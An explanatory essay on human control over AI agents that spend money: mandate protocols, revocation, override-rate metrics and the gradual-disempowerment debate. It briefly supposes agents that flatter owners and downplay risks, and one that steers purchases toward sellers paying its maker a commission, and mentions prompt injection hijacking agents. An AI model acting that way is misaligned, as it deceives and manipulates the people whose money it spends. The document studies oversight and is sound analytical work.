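# Override and Revocation Rates of AI Spending Mandates as Evidence of Human Control

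## Spending mandates and the ways an owner can intervene

A spending mandate gives software standing permission to commit an owner's money, within stated limits, without approval for each transaction. The owner may be a person or a firm. Savers give such permission to robo-advisors, which choose and rebalance investments by algorithm. Advertisers give it to the platforms that bid for advertising space on their behalf, and shoppers have begun to give it to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can carry out multi-step tasks without supervision. In each case the owner keeps some power to intervene by blocking a purchase, lowering a limit or ending the permission.

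Owners who almost never stop the software that spends for them may be in control, because the software does what they want, or they may have stopped looking. The second possibility is the worry behind the "gradual disempowerment" argument that people could lose influence through many small, convenient delegations. Judging between the two requires knowing what an owner can stop, by what means and how quickly, and what a low rate of intervention is measured against. Payment systems for AI agents are a useful place to begin, because their designers have had to write the owner's permission in a form that a computer can check.

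### One purchase, from grant to settlement

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for how an agent proves to a merchant and a bank that a person authorised it to pay. Version 0.2 was still current in August 2026. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the core specification, records the owner's permission in two signed digital documents. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much it may pay and to whom, and goes to the companies that move the money. Each document starts "open", as a list of limits, and becomes "closed" when the agent attaches it to one purchase.

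AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example in which an owner wants a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers in women's size 9. The agent drafts the open mandates and passes them to what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that runs on deterministic code with no language model. The owner reads the terms there, confirms their identity (with a fingerprint, for instance) and consents, which fixes the terms. The agent may buy only that product, from one named merchant, for no more than $200. Both mandates expire after one hour and contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the matching private key.

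The owner then leaves, and the agent fills a cart. The merchant signs the cart at $199, and the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. The agent first sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, typically a digital wallet that holds the owner's card. The provider must check the payment against every limit before it releases a payment token. The merchant runs the equivalent checks on the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks the token and takes the payment. The agent and the wallet then receive signed receipts.

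According to the specimen's timestamps, the agent signed the closed payment mandate 13 seconds after the date stamp on the owner's grant, and the closed checkout mandate 6 seconds later. These times come from a demonstration with an invented shop, so they do not indicate how long real purchases take, but they do show how little time an owner may have between granting a permission and its use. In practice, this owner exercised control when signing the grant and could next exercise it after the sale, under the 30-day returns policy that the merchant wrote into the cart.

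The quality of that first decision therefore matters a good deal, and AP2 has become stricter about it. A sample mandate from the earlier version described the purchase in ordinary English ("cool red shoes in my size"), left the merchant and product fields empty, and set an expiry time. Ordinary code can test the limits in version 0.2, and a verifier must reject any limit it does not recognise. The protocol's designers made this change because they assume that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page or in a message hijacks the agent. AP2 therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker, and its limits bound the damage from a bad purchase without ensuring a good one.

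Other parties can bring the owner back into a transaction partway through. A merchant that is unsure whether an order fits the owner's wishes can require the owner to confirm it, and a bank can require an extra identity check. The owner does not have to notice anything for either to happen.

### How revocation works, and when it takes effect

Revocation means ending a mandate before it expires, so that the software can no longer spend under it. AP2 says little about revocation. Its implementation guidance says the shopping agent *should* give users a way to manage active mandates, and it recommends short durations and notifications to keep the user in control. However, AP2 defines no revocation message, so an owner has no standard way to tell the wallet, the merchant and the payment processor that a signed mandate has been revoked.

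An owner who changes their mind therefore has three options. They can ask the agent's application to stop using the mandate, ask the wallet or card issuer to refuse the payment, or wait for the mandate to expire. The first option relies on the agent, the only participant that AP2 always treats as potentially compromised, although a careful provider can build the stop control in ordinary code that the language model cannot reach. The second should work if the request arrives before the wallet releases the token, but it depends on arrangements outside the protocol.

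This gap hardly matters for a one-hour mandate, which will often expire before the owner has noticed a problem. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, but the expiry field is optional, and AP2 also allows recurring mandates. One example permits a payment every month, up to twelve times. That mandate must stay valid for at least eleven months for the agent to make all twelve payments. Owners need a working way to revoke a mandate more the longer it lasts, because over eleven months they may lose interest, lose a job or find a cheaper supplier.

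Stripe, a large payments company, has built a more explicit mechanism called a shared payment token. Its guide for sellers, *Process payment credentials from an agent*, describes the token as a limited reference to a payment method that sits in the agent's Stripe account. ("Agent" here includes the business that operates the shopping software.) When the agent issues a token, it fixes the currency, the seller, the expiry time and the maximum amount, which it sets to match the transaction total. The seller never sees the card number.

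The agent can revoke a token at any time. Stripe then notifies the agent and the seller, and the seller can no longer create a payment with the token. According to Orb, a billing company whose software accepts these tokens, Stripe rejects any later charge immediately, in its response to the charge request. Orb treats the rejection as final and does not try another payment method, since that would defeat the purpose of the limit. Revocation does not reverse a completed payment, so the owner needs a refund or a dispute to get the money back.

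Two features of this design limit what revocation does for the owner. First, the power to revoke belongs to the agent, so the owner has to ask the agent's business to pass the request on. Second, the underlying permission remains after a token is revoked, because the payment method is still in the agent's account and the agent can issue a new token for the next purchase. To stop the spending for good, the owner must withdraw the instruction to the agent or remove the stored card. Stripe (2026) also offers agreements that underlie the tokens, but only the agent and the seller are parties to them and can terminate them at any time to revoke access.

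In Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object*, each token carries the time of its deactivation and one of four reasons: the payments reached the amount limit, the token expired, the seller resolved it, or the issuer revoked it. An analyst can therefore distinguish revoked tokens from those that ended for other reasons. These fields don't show whether the agent revoked a token because the owner objected or because a cart was abandoned.

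Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification at version 0.1, gives an autonomous mandate a lifetime of between 24 hours and 30 days, and gives the credential that the agent creates for the final purchase about five minutes. Verifiers enforce the limits on amount and payee at execution, but descriptions such as brand, colour and size are informational only, so the owner has more control over how much the agent spends than over what it buys. Because of the 30-day limit, many mandates under such a scheme would expire before an owner revoked them.

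When one agent delegates work to others, revocation must reach those agents too. *AIP* (2026), an individual internet draft that proposes a way to identify agents and authorise their actions, allows a compromised agent to be revoked immediately. The revocation reaches the agents beneath it within a set window tied to how long their credentials stay valid. During that window, a subordinate agent may keep acting under authority that the owner has already withdrawn.

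All of this may change. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes authentication standards, announced that its working group would evaluate Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and develop them into specifications for agent-initiated commerce (FIDO Alliance, 2026, *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*). The August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for online checkout, includes AP2 mandates as an optional extension that applies only where both the business and the platform support it. A standard revocation message would be a sensible addition to the FIDO work.

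### Forms of intervention, from weakest to strongest

Revocation is one of several things an owner can do. The table below orders them by how far the owner's judgement displaces the software's.

| Intervention | What the owner does | What the software can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a goal | Tells the software to aim for something else | Spend the full budget as it sees fit |
| Setting a cap | Limits amount, merchant, category or time | Decide anything inside the limit |
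| Vetoing one action | Blocks or reverses a single purchase | Make the next purchase |
| Pausing | Suspends all spending for a while | Resume on the old terms |
| Revoking | Ends the mandate | Nothing, unless the owner grants a new mandate |
| Leaving the service | Closes the account and removes the payment method | Nothing |

The table's rows are not ranked by money saved. A tight cap may prevent more loss than many vetoes, and it works while the owner is asleep. The labels can also be misleading. Revoking one of Stripe's tokens looks like the fifth row, but the agent can issue another token for the next purchase, so the effect is closer to a veto.

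An override is any act by which an owner blocks, reverses or changes a decision that the software made or was about to make. Vetoes are overrides, and so is a new goal or a lower cap if it changes what the software was going to do. A cap that the owner set at the start and never changed produces no overrides, even if it blocks a purchase every day. This matters for judging control because an owner who chose strict limits and an owner who ignores the account can both have an override rate of zero.

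### Override rate, revocation hazard and override latency

The **override rate** is the number of overrides divided by the number of decisions the owner could have overridden in the same period. The denominator depends on what counts as an override. In the AP2 specimen, the owner had 13 seconds to stop the payment before the agent signed for it, so it is doubtful that the purchase belongs in the denominator if an override means stopping a purchase in advance. If returning the shoes also counts, the purchase belongs there for 30 days.

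The **revocation hazard** is the share of mandates in force at the start of a period that owners revoke during it. If 1,000 mandates are in force on the first of the month and owners revoke 20 of them that month, the monthly hazard is 2%.

Suppose that hazard holds for a year and no mandate ends in any other way. In the second month owners revoke 2% of the remaining 980 mandates, or about 19.6, and the number revoked falls slightly each month after that. After twelve months, 0.98¹² ≈ 78.5% of the original mandates survive, and owners have revoked the other 21.5%. Multiplying 2% by 12 gives 24%, which is too high because it counts 2% of the original mandates every month, even though some have already been revoked.

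Expiry changes the result considerably. If owners still revoke 2% of the surviving mandates each month, but another 30% lapse or reach their spending limit, owners will have revoked only about 6.2% of the original thousand after a year. The hazard is identical, but fewer mandates last long enough to be revoked. The period also has to suit the mandate, because a monthly hazard is almost useless for describing permissions that last an hour.

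**Override latency** is the time from an unwanted action to the moment the owner's intervention takes effect. It has four parts:

- noticing that something is wrong;
- deciding to act;
- commanding, which includes finding the right control and using it;
- taking effect, when the command reaches the system that can stop or reverse the spending.

In a hypothetical case, an agent with a standing mandate starts buying the wrong supplies at 9:00, spending $20 an hour. The owner reads the notification at 18:00, thinks about it for ten minutes and needs another five to find the setting. If revocation then works at once, the latency is nine and a quarter hours and the agent has wasted $185. If the revocation takes a further hour to reach subordinate agents, the loss rises to $205. Eliminating that extra hour would save $20, while getting the owner to read the notification at noon would save $120.

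So a payment company can truthfully advertise instant revocation even when its customers take most of a day to stop a mandate. The company controls the last part of the delay and can shorten the first part with better alerts, but it cannot make anyone read them. If the owner had chosen a one-hour expiry, this mandate would have ended at 10:00 without any human action.

### Counting by action, by mandate or by dollar

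The same month of behaviour can also yield very different override rates, depending on the unit. Suppose 1,000 mandates produce 50,000 purchases worth $1 million in total. Owners block or reverse 100 of those purchases, mostly large ones, which are worth $40,000 together and fall under 80 mandates.

| Unit | Overridden | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 100 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Mandates with at least one override | 80 | 1,000 | 8% |
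| Dollars | $40,000 | $1,000,000 | 4% |

A company could correctly quote the first row to show how well its agent performs, and a critic could correctly quote the second to show that many customers have had to intervene. The dollar figure is probably the most informative about financial control because it reflects that these owners let small purchases through and stopped big ones, but a handful of very large transactions can dominate it.

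The per-purchase rate is also the easiest to shift without any change in what people do. If the agent split every purchase into ten small payments, the month would contain 500,000 decisions, and the same 100 interventions would give a rate of 0.02%. This is a practical concern because AP2's designers cite very small payments as one intended use of digital currencies. As agents make more and smaller transactions, the override rate per action will tend to fall even if owners watch just as closely.

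Revocation poses a different problem, because a revoked mandate stops producing decisions. Suppose that owners in this example, instead of blocking single purchases, revoke 20 mandates on the first day of the month, each of which would have produced 50 purchases. The intervention rate is 0.04% if we divide the 20 revocations by the 49,000 purchases made under the other mandates, but 2% if we divide the 1,000 prevented purchases by the 50,000 that would have been made without the revocations. The 2% figure depends on an assumption about what the software would have bought, since nobody can observe the prevented purchases.

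## Two opposed readings of a low override rate

Writers on AI and human control have developed two opposed interpretations of rare intervention at length. Some regard it as the normal result of successful delegation, and others as the way people could lose control without a struggle. These writers mostly discuss the economy as a whole and rarely mention permissions to spend.

### The case for benign delegation

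Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, a method they call revealed preference. Applied to spending mandates, the argument would be that an owner who can easily end a mandate at any time, but keeps it, probably prefers it to the alternatives. This is a reconstruction, since no author has made the argument about spending mandates.

A low override rate is stronger evidence that owners are satisfied when cancelling is easy. If cancelling takes two minutes and an owner values her time at $30 an hour, she has a reason to cancel any mandate that she expects to lose her more than $1 through overpriced or unwanted goods. If millions of owners keep their mandates under these conditions, the software probably serves most of them tolerably well.

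However, the fact that the owner stays is weak evidence of her preferences unless she has a rough idea of what the software is buying, knows that she can cancel, and has somewhere better to go. A defender of the argument could reply that she doesn't need to study every purchase, because she will notice a serious failure when her account is overdrawn or her cupboard is empty. That reply works for goods that never arrive, but she could easily miss prices that run 3% too high.

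In ordinary management, a finance director who gives a buyer a budget in January and reverses two of the buyer's 900 orders by December still controls purchasing, because she chose the buyer on their record, reads the monthly figures and can replace the buyer. If she had to reverse one order in three, we would conclude that she had hired badly.

Nobody seems to have used this comparison to interpret override rates, but *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) draws more general lessons for AI from the way organisations delegate. Employees may have private aims, which most present-day AI agents arguably lack, although faults in their alignment can still lead agents to act against their users' wishes. The paper also discusses span of control, the number of subordinates one manager can supervise, and how many agents a person can oversee reliably without excessive fatigue. The comparison with the finance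 director weakens here because she can follow what six buyers are doing, whereas an owner cannot follow agents that make 500 small payments a day in the same way. The absence of reversals is therefore weaker evidence that the agents are performing well.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has stated the benign view most directly. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and does not require approving every action. The company had argued this before, and it sees further support in its finding that experienced users of its coding agent let it run without approval more often and interrupt it more often. It advises policymakers against requiring human approval of every action, because such a rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

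Anthropic also trains its models to stop and ask when they are unsure, and an agent that asks before a doubtful purchase leaves the owner with less to override. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its strongest evidence comes from software, where a user can run the code to see whether it works. The company acknowledges that checking an agent's work in finance may take considerably more effort.

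The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard approval of every decision as an extreme form of oversight that removes most of the benefit of automation. In most settings, they argue, the human approver becomes a rubber stamp, or a less safe competitor wins the business. They prefer methods that need less attention:

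- audits before and during use;
- monitoring that alerts a person when a system behaves unexpectedly;
- circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold;
- access to no more than the task requires;
- actions that people can reverse.

A spending cap, a short expiry and a 30-day returns policy would all fit on this list, and an owner who relied on them might override almost nothing. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on AI should lie outside the AI system, so that it cannot escape them by improving its own design. A card limit enforced by a bank is one example.

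Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to preserve human control, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They accept that companies have often neglected safety when other people bore the consequences of accidents, and they look to regulation to correct this. Spending mandates may need such regulation, because the owner pays for a bad purchase while the company running the agent may earn a commission on it.

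### The case for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. In their account, institutions serve people partly because of explicit control, as governments and companies respond to how people vote and what they buy. Institutions also need people. Governments need taxpayers and companies need workers, so both have some reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content even when nobody orders them to.

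AI can weaken both of these ties. As it takes over work and decisions, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, whose governments live on income from resources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. People may also give up some of their explicit control by letting AI decide what they buy and where they invest.

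Competition then makes the change hard to resist, because a firm that insists on strict human oversight may act more slowly and pay more than a rival that does not. If an institution already rewards results that people dislike, AI may pursue those rewards more aggressively than human staff would. Losses of influence in one area can also spread to others, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which also shape economic behaviour.

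By the end of this process, people may have too little influence left to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that prosperity could hide the decline, since people can become richer while influencing a smaller share of economic decisions. Elections could likewise continue on schedule while mattering less.

Their paper discusses delegated spending and investment but does not interpret override rates, so the extension to mandates is a reconstruction. A shop selling to a human customer has to persuade that person at each sale, so it has a reason to show clear prices and accept returns. Under a standing mandate, the shop mainly has to satisfy the agent's criteria, and the company running the agent mainly needs the owner's attention at the start. Neither loses much business if the cancellation page stops working, because so few owners visit it.

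Competition can lead firms to drop human review. Suppose a retailer's software buys $10 million of stock a year and makes mistakes that cost $50,000. Two human reviewers could prevent $40,000 of that loss, but their wages come to $120,000, so the retailer saves $80,000 by dropping the review. Its rivals face the same costs and do the same. Supporters of benign delegation would call this a sensible saving, and for a single firm it is hard to disagree. But once every retailer has dropped the review, few people in the trade may still know how to buy stock, and no firm had to count that loss when it made its decision.

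The disempowerment argument also needs an explanation of how a right can become ineffective when nobody has taken it away. For example, the owner might forget how to use it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* describes an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. After three years of automatic purchasing, an owner may still be able to revoke the mandate but not know what a fair price is, which supplier to try, or what else will stop working if they do.

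The control may also deteriorate, because companies tend to maintain the features that customers use, and a fault in a rarely used one can go unnoticed until somebody needs it. If most shoppers use agents, shops may also close the phone lines and simple websites that served everyone else. An owner who revokes a mandate will then have worse alternatives than when they granted it.

Finally, the right may lose its value as a threat. The possibility that customers will leave can restrain a supplier even if none do, as long as the supplier thinks they might. After several years without cancellations, the supplier may raise its prices a little and learn how much its customers will tolerate.

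The British monarchy is an extreme case. Every act of Parliament still needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. This override rate of zero over three centuries reflects a power that nobody now expects the monarch to use. The history also suggests a limit to the disempowerment argument, because Parliament won much of its authority through a civil war and the removal of a king, and the monarchs of the time knew they were losing power.

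### Replies from each side

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, disputes the economic part of the argument. The notes argue that competition may force people to stop supervising AI, but does not force them to give up ownership. A person could compete by letting AI make money "with 0 oversight or need to check in with me" and still own the income. If the AI reliably served its owner's interests, handing over decisions could even increase the owner's effective control, because the AI would make fewer mistakes. The notes add that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond. They concede that economic power could concentrate among the small fraction of people who own significant capital.

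*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that owning capital is not enough to keep humans from losing power. It compares this to the landed aristocracy, which owned a great deal of capital when industrialisation began but still lost influence to the people who built and ran the new industries.

The same disagreement appears in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, where a co-author admits to having "very little sense of what my current stocks are doing". A critic accepts this but replies that companies mostly act in their shareholders' interests, so an inattentive shareholder usually does well anyway.

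The critic is probably right about shares, but other people help protect shareholders. Auditors check the accounts, directors can dismiss managers, and other investors sell when they dislike what they see. An inattentive shareholder benefits without doing any of this work. Some mandate owners may have similar protection, for example if a platform sees many complaints about one seller and removes it. But that protection depends on some owners paying attention, and if none do, an individual owner has much less reason to trust the system.

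*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) challenges the claim that market forces will preserve control. Each transfer of a decision to an agent can look reasonable and remain well controlled, even as the transfers together gradually disempower people. Companies may not notice, because they hardly treat people's loss of control over their own lives as a corporate risk. This is a serious objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, because companies have a financial reason to fix software that wastes money but may not lose any when software buys competently and its owners forget how to choose.

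The argument from revealed preference faces a further difficulty, which the same online discussion raises in general terms. Most choices involve trade-offs, and an AI assistant can influence a person's decision by emphasising the benefits or the drawbacks. People may also prefer not to think about some subjects, and an assistant that respects this wish is following their preferences even if they end up worse off. An owner's contentment with a mandate may thus result partly from how the agent describes its own performance. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds a version of this scenario more convincing than expected. In that version, people increasingly choose AI products that flatter them and play down the risks, and the minority who want candid advice shrinks.

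In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that the critics keep shifting the burden of preserving human influence from one system to another. Something similar could happen with payments. The company running the agent might point to the owner's right to revoke, while the owner assumes that the wallet will block anything suspicious, and the wallet provider checks only that the payment fits the limits the owner signed. A suspicious payment within those limits could then go through because each party relied on another to stop it.

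Defenders of delegation can reasonably reply that "disempowerment" should mean more than dependence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, requires both the loss of meaningful influence and the permanent absence of realistic ways to restore it. Temporary delegation and interruptions of control that eventually end do not meet that standard. By this definition, a low override rate could never establish permanent disempowerment, however many products it covered, and could at most suggest that people were losing the habit of intervening.

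### What each reading predicts

A single low override rate is compatible with both readings, but they differ on how the rate should respond when conditions change. The predictions below are reconstructions, because neither side has published forecasts for spending mandates.

| Change | If delegation is benign | If owners are losing control |
|---|---|---|
| The software makes more errors | Overrides rise soon afterwards, especially for costly errors | Overrides hardly change, or rise only after a large loss or an outside warning |
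| Cancelling becomes easier | Few owners leave, provided that leaving was already cheap | Many leave if effort was holding them back; few leave if they have stopped looking |
| Owners gain experience | They approve fewer actions in advance but intervene more selectively | They approve less, intervene less and know less about what the software buys |

The clearest test is probably whether owners catch more errors when the agent makes more of them. Suppose an agent makes 10 unwanted purchases in every 1,000 and its owners stop or reverse eight, a catch rate of 80%. If unwanted purchases double to 20, attentive owners should catch about 16. If they still catch only eight, the catch rate has fallen to 40%, even though the override rate is still 0.8%. That would be strong evidence against benign delegation, at least if the new errors were as costly and as easy to spot as the old ones.

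Making cancellation easier is a less reliable test. If many owners leave as soon as a company adds a simple cancel button, their staying until then was poor evidence that they were content. If hardly any leave, they may be satisfied, or they may have stopped paying attention and never seen the button. A company could separate these explanations by telling a random half of the owners what their mandates had bought and at what price, then offering everyone the same easy way to cancel. Similar cancellation rates in the two groups would support the benign reading. A much higher rate among the informed owners would suggest that people had stayed because they lacked this information.

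Experience should also help distinguish the readings, and the behaviour of Anthropic's coding users fits benign delegation better. However, Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that its default settings push new users towards approving each action. Owners of spending agents may also learn less from experience if they rarely find out which purchases were bad. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests supplementing usage figures with interviews, partly because many people will see growing delegation as a sign that AI is doing valuable work. Interviewers could ask long-standing owners what their agent bought last month and how they would manage without it.

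The disempowerment reading would lose support if owners of old mandates continued to catch new kinds of error, revocation worked when people tried it, and those who revoked could easily return to shopping for themselves or switch to a rival. Even then, its supporters could fairly reply that one product meeting these conditions proves little, because their argument concerns the combined effect of many delegations. But this makes the argument difficult to refute with evidence from any one market.

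Kulveit and colleagues propose a broader measure, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, which researchers could follow across the economy. To use it, they would have to decide what counts as supervision. An owner who receives an alert for every purchase and can stop the agent at any time seems to meet Anthropic's standard of being in a position to intervene. But if that owner has not opened an alert since March, a stricter researcher would count everything the agent has bought since then as unsupervised.

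## What an override rate depends on: errors, attention and the cost of acting

A low override rate fits both benign delegation and gradual disempowerment, so the rate alone supports neither. To choose between them, we need to know how often the software makes unwanted purchases and what share of those its owners stop.

### Four quantities behind one rate

An owner will stop an unwanted purchase only if she notices it in time and the loss is large enough to be worth the effort. Owners also sometimes block purchases they would have wanted, for instance because they don't recognise the seller's name on an alert. Four quantities describe all this:

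- *e* is the share of the software's actions that the owner would not want;
- *a* is the chance that the owner notices an unwanted action in time to stop or reverse it;
- *p* is the chance, once she has noticed, that the loss is worth the effort of acting;
- *f* is the share of wanted actions that she overrides by mistake.

Owners stop a share *a·p* of the unwanted actions, and this is the catch rate. Unwanted actions make up a share *e* of all actions, so justified overrides make up *e·a·p*. Owners also override a share *f* of the remaining 1 − *e*, the actions they wanted. Adding the two kinds of override gives:

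override rate = *e·a·p* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

The model assumes that an owner who notices a bad purchase and thinks it worth stopping will succeed. A hard-to-find cancel button therefore lowers *p*, and a stop command that is too slow lowers *a*. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly separates monitoring a system from intervening in it.

Suppose for now that owners never block a good purchase, so *f* is zero. The table compares two groups of owners whose agents each make 10,000 purchases.

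| | Good software, attentive owners | Poor software, inattentive owners |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted share (*e*) | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of noticing in time (*a*) | 90% | 9% |
| Chance that acting is worthwhile (*p*) | 90% | 90% |
| **Override rate** | **0.81%** | **0.81%** |
| **Catch rate** | **81%** | **8.1%** |
| Unwanted purchases | 100 | 1,000 |
| Stopped or reversed | 81 | 81 |
| Let through | 19 | 919 |

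A company that counted only overrides would see 81 in each group and could not tell the groups apart, even though the inattentive owners end up with about 48 times as many unwanted purchases. The company can infer from the override rate only that at least 0.81% of purchases were unwanted, since owners in this example block only unwanted purchases.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The share of people who test positive depends on how many are ill, how many of the ill the test detects, and how many healthy people it flags by mistake. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how to work backwards to the true figure. In the terms used here, their formula becomes:

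*e* = (override rate − *f*) / (*a·p* − *f*)

With an override rate of 0.81% and no mistaken overrides, a catch rate of 81% implies that 1% of purchases were unwanted, and a catch rate of 8.1% implies 10%. The formula fails when the catch rate equals *f*, because owners are then as likely to block a good purchase as a bad one, and the override rate stays the same however many errors the software makes.

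### Small losses and low catch rates

Attentive owners can still have a low catch rate if they decide that most unwanted purchases are not worth the time it takes to stop them. If 10% of purchases are unwanted, and owners notice 90% of those but think only 9% of the ones they notice are worth stopping, the override rate is again 0.81% and the catch rate is 8.1%.

Owners may be right to let small unwanted purchases go. Suppose that of 1,000 unwanted purchases, 910 waste 50 cents each and 90 waste $100 each. Owners notice 90% of both kinds but stop only the expensive ones they notice, so they stop 81 purchases and save $8,100 of a possible $9,455. Their catch rate is 8.1% by number and 86% by value.

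However, small losses can add up. An agent that overpays by 50 cents on each of 40 purchases a week costs its owner $1,040 a year, although no single overpayment would be worth five minutes of her time. She would have good reason to act if she saw the yearly total, but she doesn't see it when she only gets an alert for each purchase.

Attention can also be uneven. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asked employers how they used software that scores job applicants. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, employers generally said that managers reviewed the scores and chose candidates themselves, but the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring applicants. For those applicants, *a* was close to zero. A manager who ignored low scorers but regularly overruled the software about high scorers could still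 have a substantial override rate.

### Why a high rate is no easier to interpret

Suppose now that owners override 8.1% of purchases, ten times as many as before. At least three situations could produce this rate.

| Situation | Unwanted share (*e*) | Catch rate (*a·p*) | Mistaken overrides (*f*) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor software, vigilant owners | 10% | 81% | 0 | 8.1% |
| Very poor software, distracted owners | 30% | 27% | 0 | 8.1% |
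| Good software, suspicious owners | 1% | 81% | 7.4% | 8.1% |

The vigilant owners have the same poor software as the inattentive owners in the earlier table, so their higher override rate is due entirely to closer attention. The distracted owners let through errors amounting to more than a fifth of everything the software buys. The suspicious owners catch most of the rare errors, but nine in ten of their overrides block something they wanted.

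Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which treats a person's ability to tell good from bad and their readiness to intervene as separate. An owner who becomes more suspicious will stop more bad purchases and more good ones. Her override rate rises even though her judgement has not improved. A company that rewarded its staff for overriding software could therefore easily get more overrides and worse decisions.

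### Telling inattention from effort

Researchers who study household finance have had to separate *a* from *p*, because people often stay with a poor arrangement for years. In *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D*, Heiss, McFadden and colleagues (2019) studied the American programme that subsidises private prescription drug insurance. Members can choose among about 50 plans each year, and those who do nothing usually stay in their old plan.

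A member may stay in her insurance plan because she never considered the alternatives, because she found a better plan but thought switching was too much trouble, or because her plan was the best. The records show only that she stayed. To separate these explanations, Heiss and colleagues used the choices of people who had no plan to keep, either because they had just joined or because their insurer had withdrawn their plan without a replacement. These people had to look at the available plans. They were similar to the other members in education and poverty and had similar plans to choose from, so their choices indicated what the others would probably have preferred if they had looked.

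On these estimates, members with a plan to fall back on had an average 32% chance of paying attention in a given year. According to Heiss and colleagues, as few as 10% switched plans, so perhaps a third of those who paid attention did so. Most members spent more than they needed to, so the low switching rate is hard to take as a sign that they had chosen well.

Andersen, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Inaction in Household Finance*, faced a similar puzzle in Denmark, where households can replace an expensive fixed-rate mortgage with a cheaper one even if their home has lost value. About half of the mortgages that would have been worth replacing were still in place four years later. Andersen and colleagues fitted several models to more than nine million quarterly records:

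- A model in which every household paid attention but disliked the hassle implied that households valued the hassle at about $69,000, which is absurd.
- A model with inattention and no hassle implied that 92% of households were "asleep" in any quarter, meaning that they would not have refinanced however much they stood to save.
- A model with both implied that 84% were asleep and that the hassle was worth about $1,700.

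The same inaction can thus be interpreted as strong reluctance to act or as widespread inattention, depending on what the researcher assumes. Andersen and colleagues point out that if they had seen each household only once, hidden costs could have explained any pattern. They could reject that explanation because they followed households as interest rates changed. In 35% of refinancings, the household had previously passed up a better opportunity, which makes no sense if it was always watching and waiting for the saving to exceed a fixed cost.

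A company's override rate for a single month, like one quarter of the Danish records, is much more informative when compared with rates from months with different conditions.

### Meaningful human control

A philosophical account of control helps explain why past overrides are insufficient evidence of human control. It comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

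A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons, such as a person's goals, plans and values, and would behave differently if those reasons were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the idea from Robert Nozick, who argued that someone knows a fact only if they would not have believed it had it been false. They illustrate it with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It classified new pictures correctly by detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

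A spending agent can also be right for the wrong reason. Imagine two agents that buy a family's groceries for a year without an override. One reads the family's notes before each order, and the other repeats its January order. In December a child develops a nut allergy and the parents write it down. The first agent stops buying peanut butter, but the second buys another jar. Until then both had error and override rates of zero, even though only the first was checking what the family wanted.

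The parents may notice the jar and send it back. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the people who operate a system as part of it, so an attentive owner can make up for software that doesn't adapt. But owners may be slow to see that their needs have changed. Heiss and colleagues found that members of the drug programme were more likely to reconsider their plan after its price rose, but no more likely after developing a chronic illness that required expensive drugs.

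The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects. It fails if the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders who accept it but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then has both the knowledge and the motive to prevent an accident.

This account partly supports both sides of the dispute over low override rates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can keep control from a distance if the system tracks their reasons, so a person need not always decide on each attack shortly before it happens. By the same argument, an owner need not approve or veto individual purchases. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that following the correct procedure at the start doesn't guarantee control, because the person may not understand the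 system. An owner who clicked "agree" on a mandate may not understand it either.

The account also leaves open *whose* reasons the system must track. An agent that steers its owner towards sellers who pay its maker a commission could be tracking the maker's reasons perfectly. It would then be under human control, even though its owner would not be the one controlling it. For spending mandates, the standard has to be whether the agent responds to the person whose money it spends.

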